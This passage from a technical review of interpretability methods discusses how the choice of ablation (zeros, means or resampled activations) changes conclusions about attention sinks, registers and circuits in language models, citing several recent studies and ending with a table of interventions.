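The massive activations in LLaMA2 vary by only 1–6% of their size, so their mean is close to a normal value, provided the researcher averages only over sink tokens. In texts of 4,096 tokens, LLaMA2-13B has massive activations on the first token alone. Averaging a coordinate with a massive activation over every position would shrink its value from −1,277.5 to roughly −0.3, and writing this average into the first token would amount to zero ablation. Two "mean ablation" experiments could therefore reach opposite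 conclusions about the same sink. Owen and colleagues avoided a milder version of this problem by computing separate means for first tokens and later ones.

Averaging at each position has its own problem when prompts differ in length, as they do in the name-completion data. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

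Even an imperfect mean may be good enough for some purposes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes their circuits small. It tests the circuits by setting everything outside them to its mean, and acknowledges that this is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. In early results, the circuits performed much worse with resampled values than with means. The paper argues that an implausible state should harm performance much more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to make a bad circuit look good.

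This argument is fair when the claim is that a circuit is sufficient, because extra damage counts against that claim and makes the test conservative. Sink ablations are usually meant to show how much the model needs the sink, with more damage taken as evidence of greater need. Extra damage from an implausible state therefore makes the sink look more important.

### When a resampled state contradicts the rest of the input

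Resampling inserts a state that the model produced for another input. Li and Janson distinguish two ways this can distort the later layers' computation. The layers may process the input as if it were the other one, even if the combined state looks normal. Or they may receive information that conflicts with the rest of the input and respond in a way they never did in training.

Parodi and colleagues' shuffling made the conflict between patches and registers about as strong as possible, because a photograph's patches could be processed with registers from a picture of a dog in one block and from a picture of an aeroplane in the next. The scores still stayed within a point of the originals. The objection that this conflict causes extra damage has little force here, because there was almost no damage to explain. It would matter much more if shuffling had lowered the scores, because the conflict,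 rather than the lost content, could then have caused the drop.

If mean-ablating a register has no effect, the network can do without the register's content, but it may still use that content when it is available. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the heads that normally perform a task. In one study they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A network might similarly rely on the patches when the register's content is missing.

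To find parts that can replace one another, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend reversing the experiment by starting from a damaged run and restoring one part at a time. For the four registers, that amounts to zeroing three and leaving one intact, which would also help explain how they interact.

### Whether circuit findings survive a change of method

Ablation studies would be hard to trust if their results generally depended on the choice of replacement. Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuit scores can change substantially with the ablation method, and several papers from 2026 check whether their own findings do too.

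The most reassuring result comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which studied six tasks in five models of up to four billion parameters. It defined a task's circuit as the parts that rank in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. It replaced each circuit once with zeros and once with means, and measured the loss of accuracy on all six tasks each time. The means were calculated separately for each position from altered versions of the target task's prompts.

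Over the 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the losses from replacing values with zeros and with means had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks. For circuits made of single neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers found the circuit. Removing a circuit of heads and blocks also did more damage than removing random heads and blocks. The extra loss averaged 56% of the intact accuracy with zeros and 59% with means for circuits found with one search method, but only 11% and 14% for those found with the other. The paper's conclusions held with both zeros and means.

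This study also includes a sink head. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks share three attention heads, one of which gives the opening token 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. The ablation removes the head's output but leaves the opening token's state intact, so the agreement between methods can't be extended to zeroing that state.

Other findings depended more on the choice of replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behaviour in few connections and normally fills in the rest with values from an altered prompt. When it used mean values instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

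*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when activations were replaced with resampled values, but in none when they were replaced with means, and it vanished when they were replaced with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from specialisation. The comparison with means is hard to interpret, though, because using means reduced the accuracy of the circuits' shared core to 0.5% or less in the larger models, and an advantage measured in a model that no longer works may not mean much.

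The difference may lie in how much of the network the researchers replace. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removes only a circuit, whereas the fragile results come from keeping a small circuit and replacing almost everything else. *Circuit Condensation* also suggests that sensitivity increases with the number of connections replaced. Sinks could be part of the reason, because zeroing everything outside a circuit may remove the block that writes the massive activations, and with it the sink that every remaining head relies on. Repeating the tests with the opening token exempt from replacement, as Li and Janson do, would show how much losing the sink contributes.

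A better method can also make results less sensitive to the choice of replacement values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.603 when the replacement values were zeros and 0.753 when they were means. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for what else has failed, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across zeros, means, resampled values and matched noise.

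*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of a fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, then reports how much the results differ. This is more cautious than assuming that one circuit is right under every method. The same practice would suit sinks, for which the results differ more than for almost any other part of a model.

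### Matching the intervention to the question

Each intervention answers a different question about a sink, and each has a weakness that the others don't remove.

| Question | Intervention | Experiments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model need what the token holds about this input? | Replace its state with the mean, matched noise or the state from another input | Parodi and colleagues on registers; Sun, Chen and colleagues on registers and massive activations; Owen and colleagues on 18 language models | The effect is zero by construction if every text opens with the same token |
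| Does the trained model need the constant? | Compare zeroing with the mean, then test whether the damage passes through unusual later activity | The same three studies made the comparison; Cunningham and Cirone, and Fu and colleagues, zeroed only the value vector | The comparison mixes the loss of the constant with the harm from a novel state, and the follow-up test has yet to be applied to sinks |
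| Does the trained model need this token as its sink? | Delete the token from the softmax | Xiao and colleagues on the first tokens; Kang and colleagues on image tokens; Lu and colleagues on high-norm patches | Another token may take over as the sink |
| Could a model do without sinks? | Train a model with a different attention design | Gu and colleagues with sigmoid attention; Qiu and colleagues, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues, with gates | All the other weights change too, and the new design may do the sink's job in another way |
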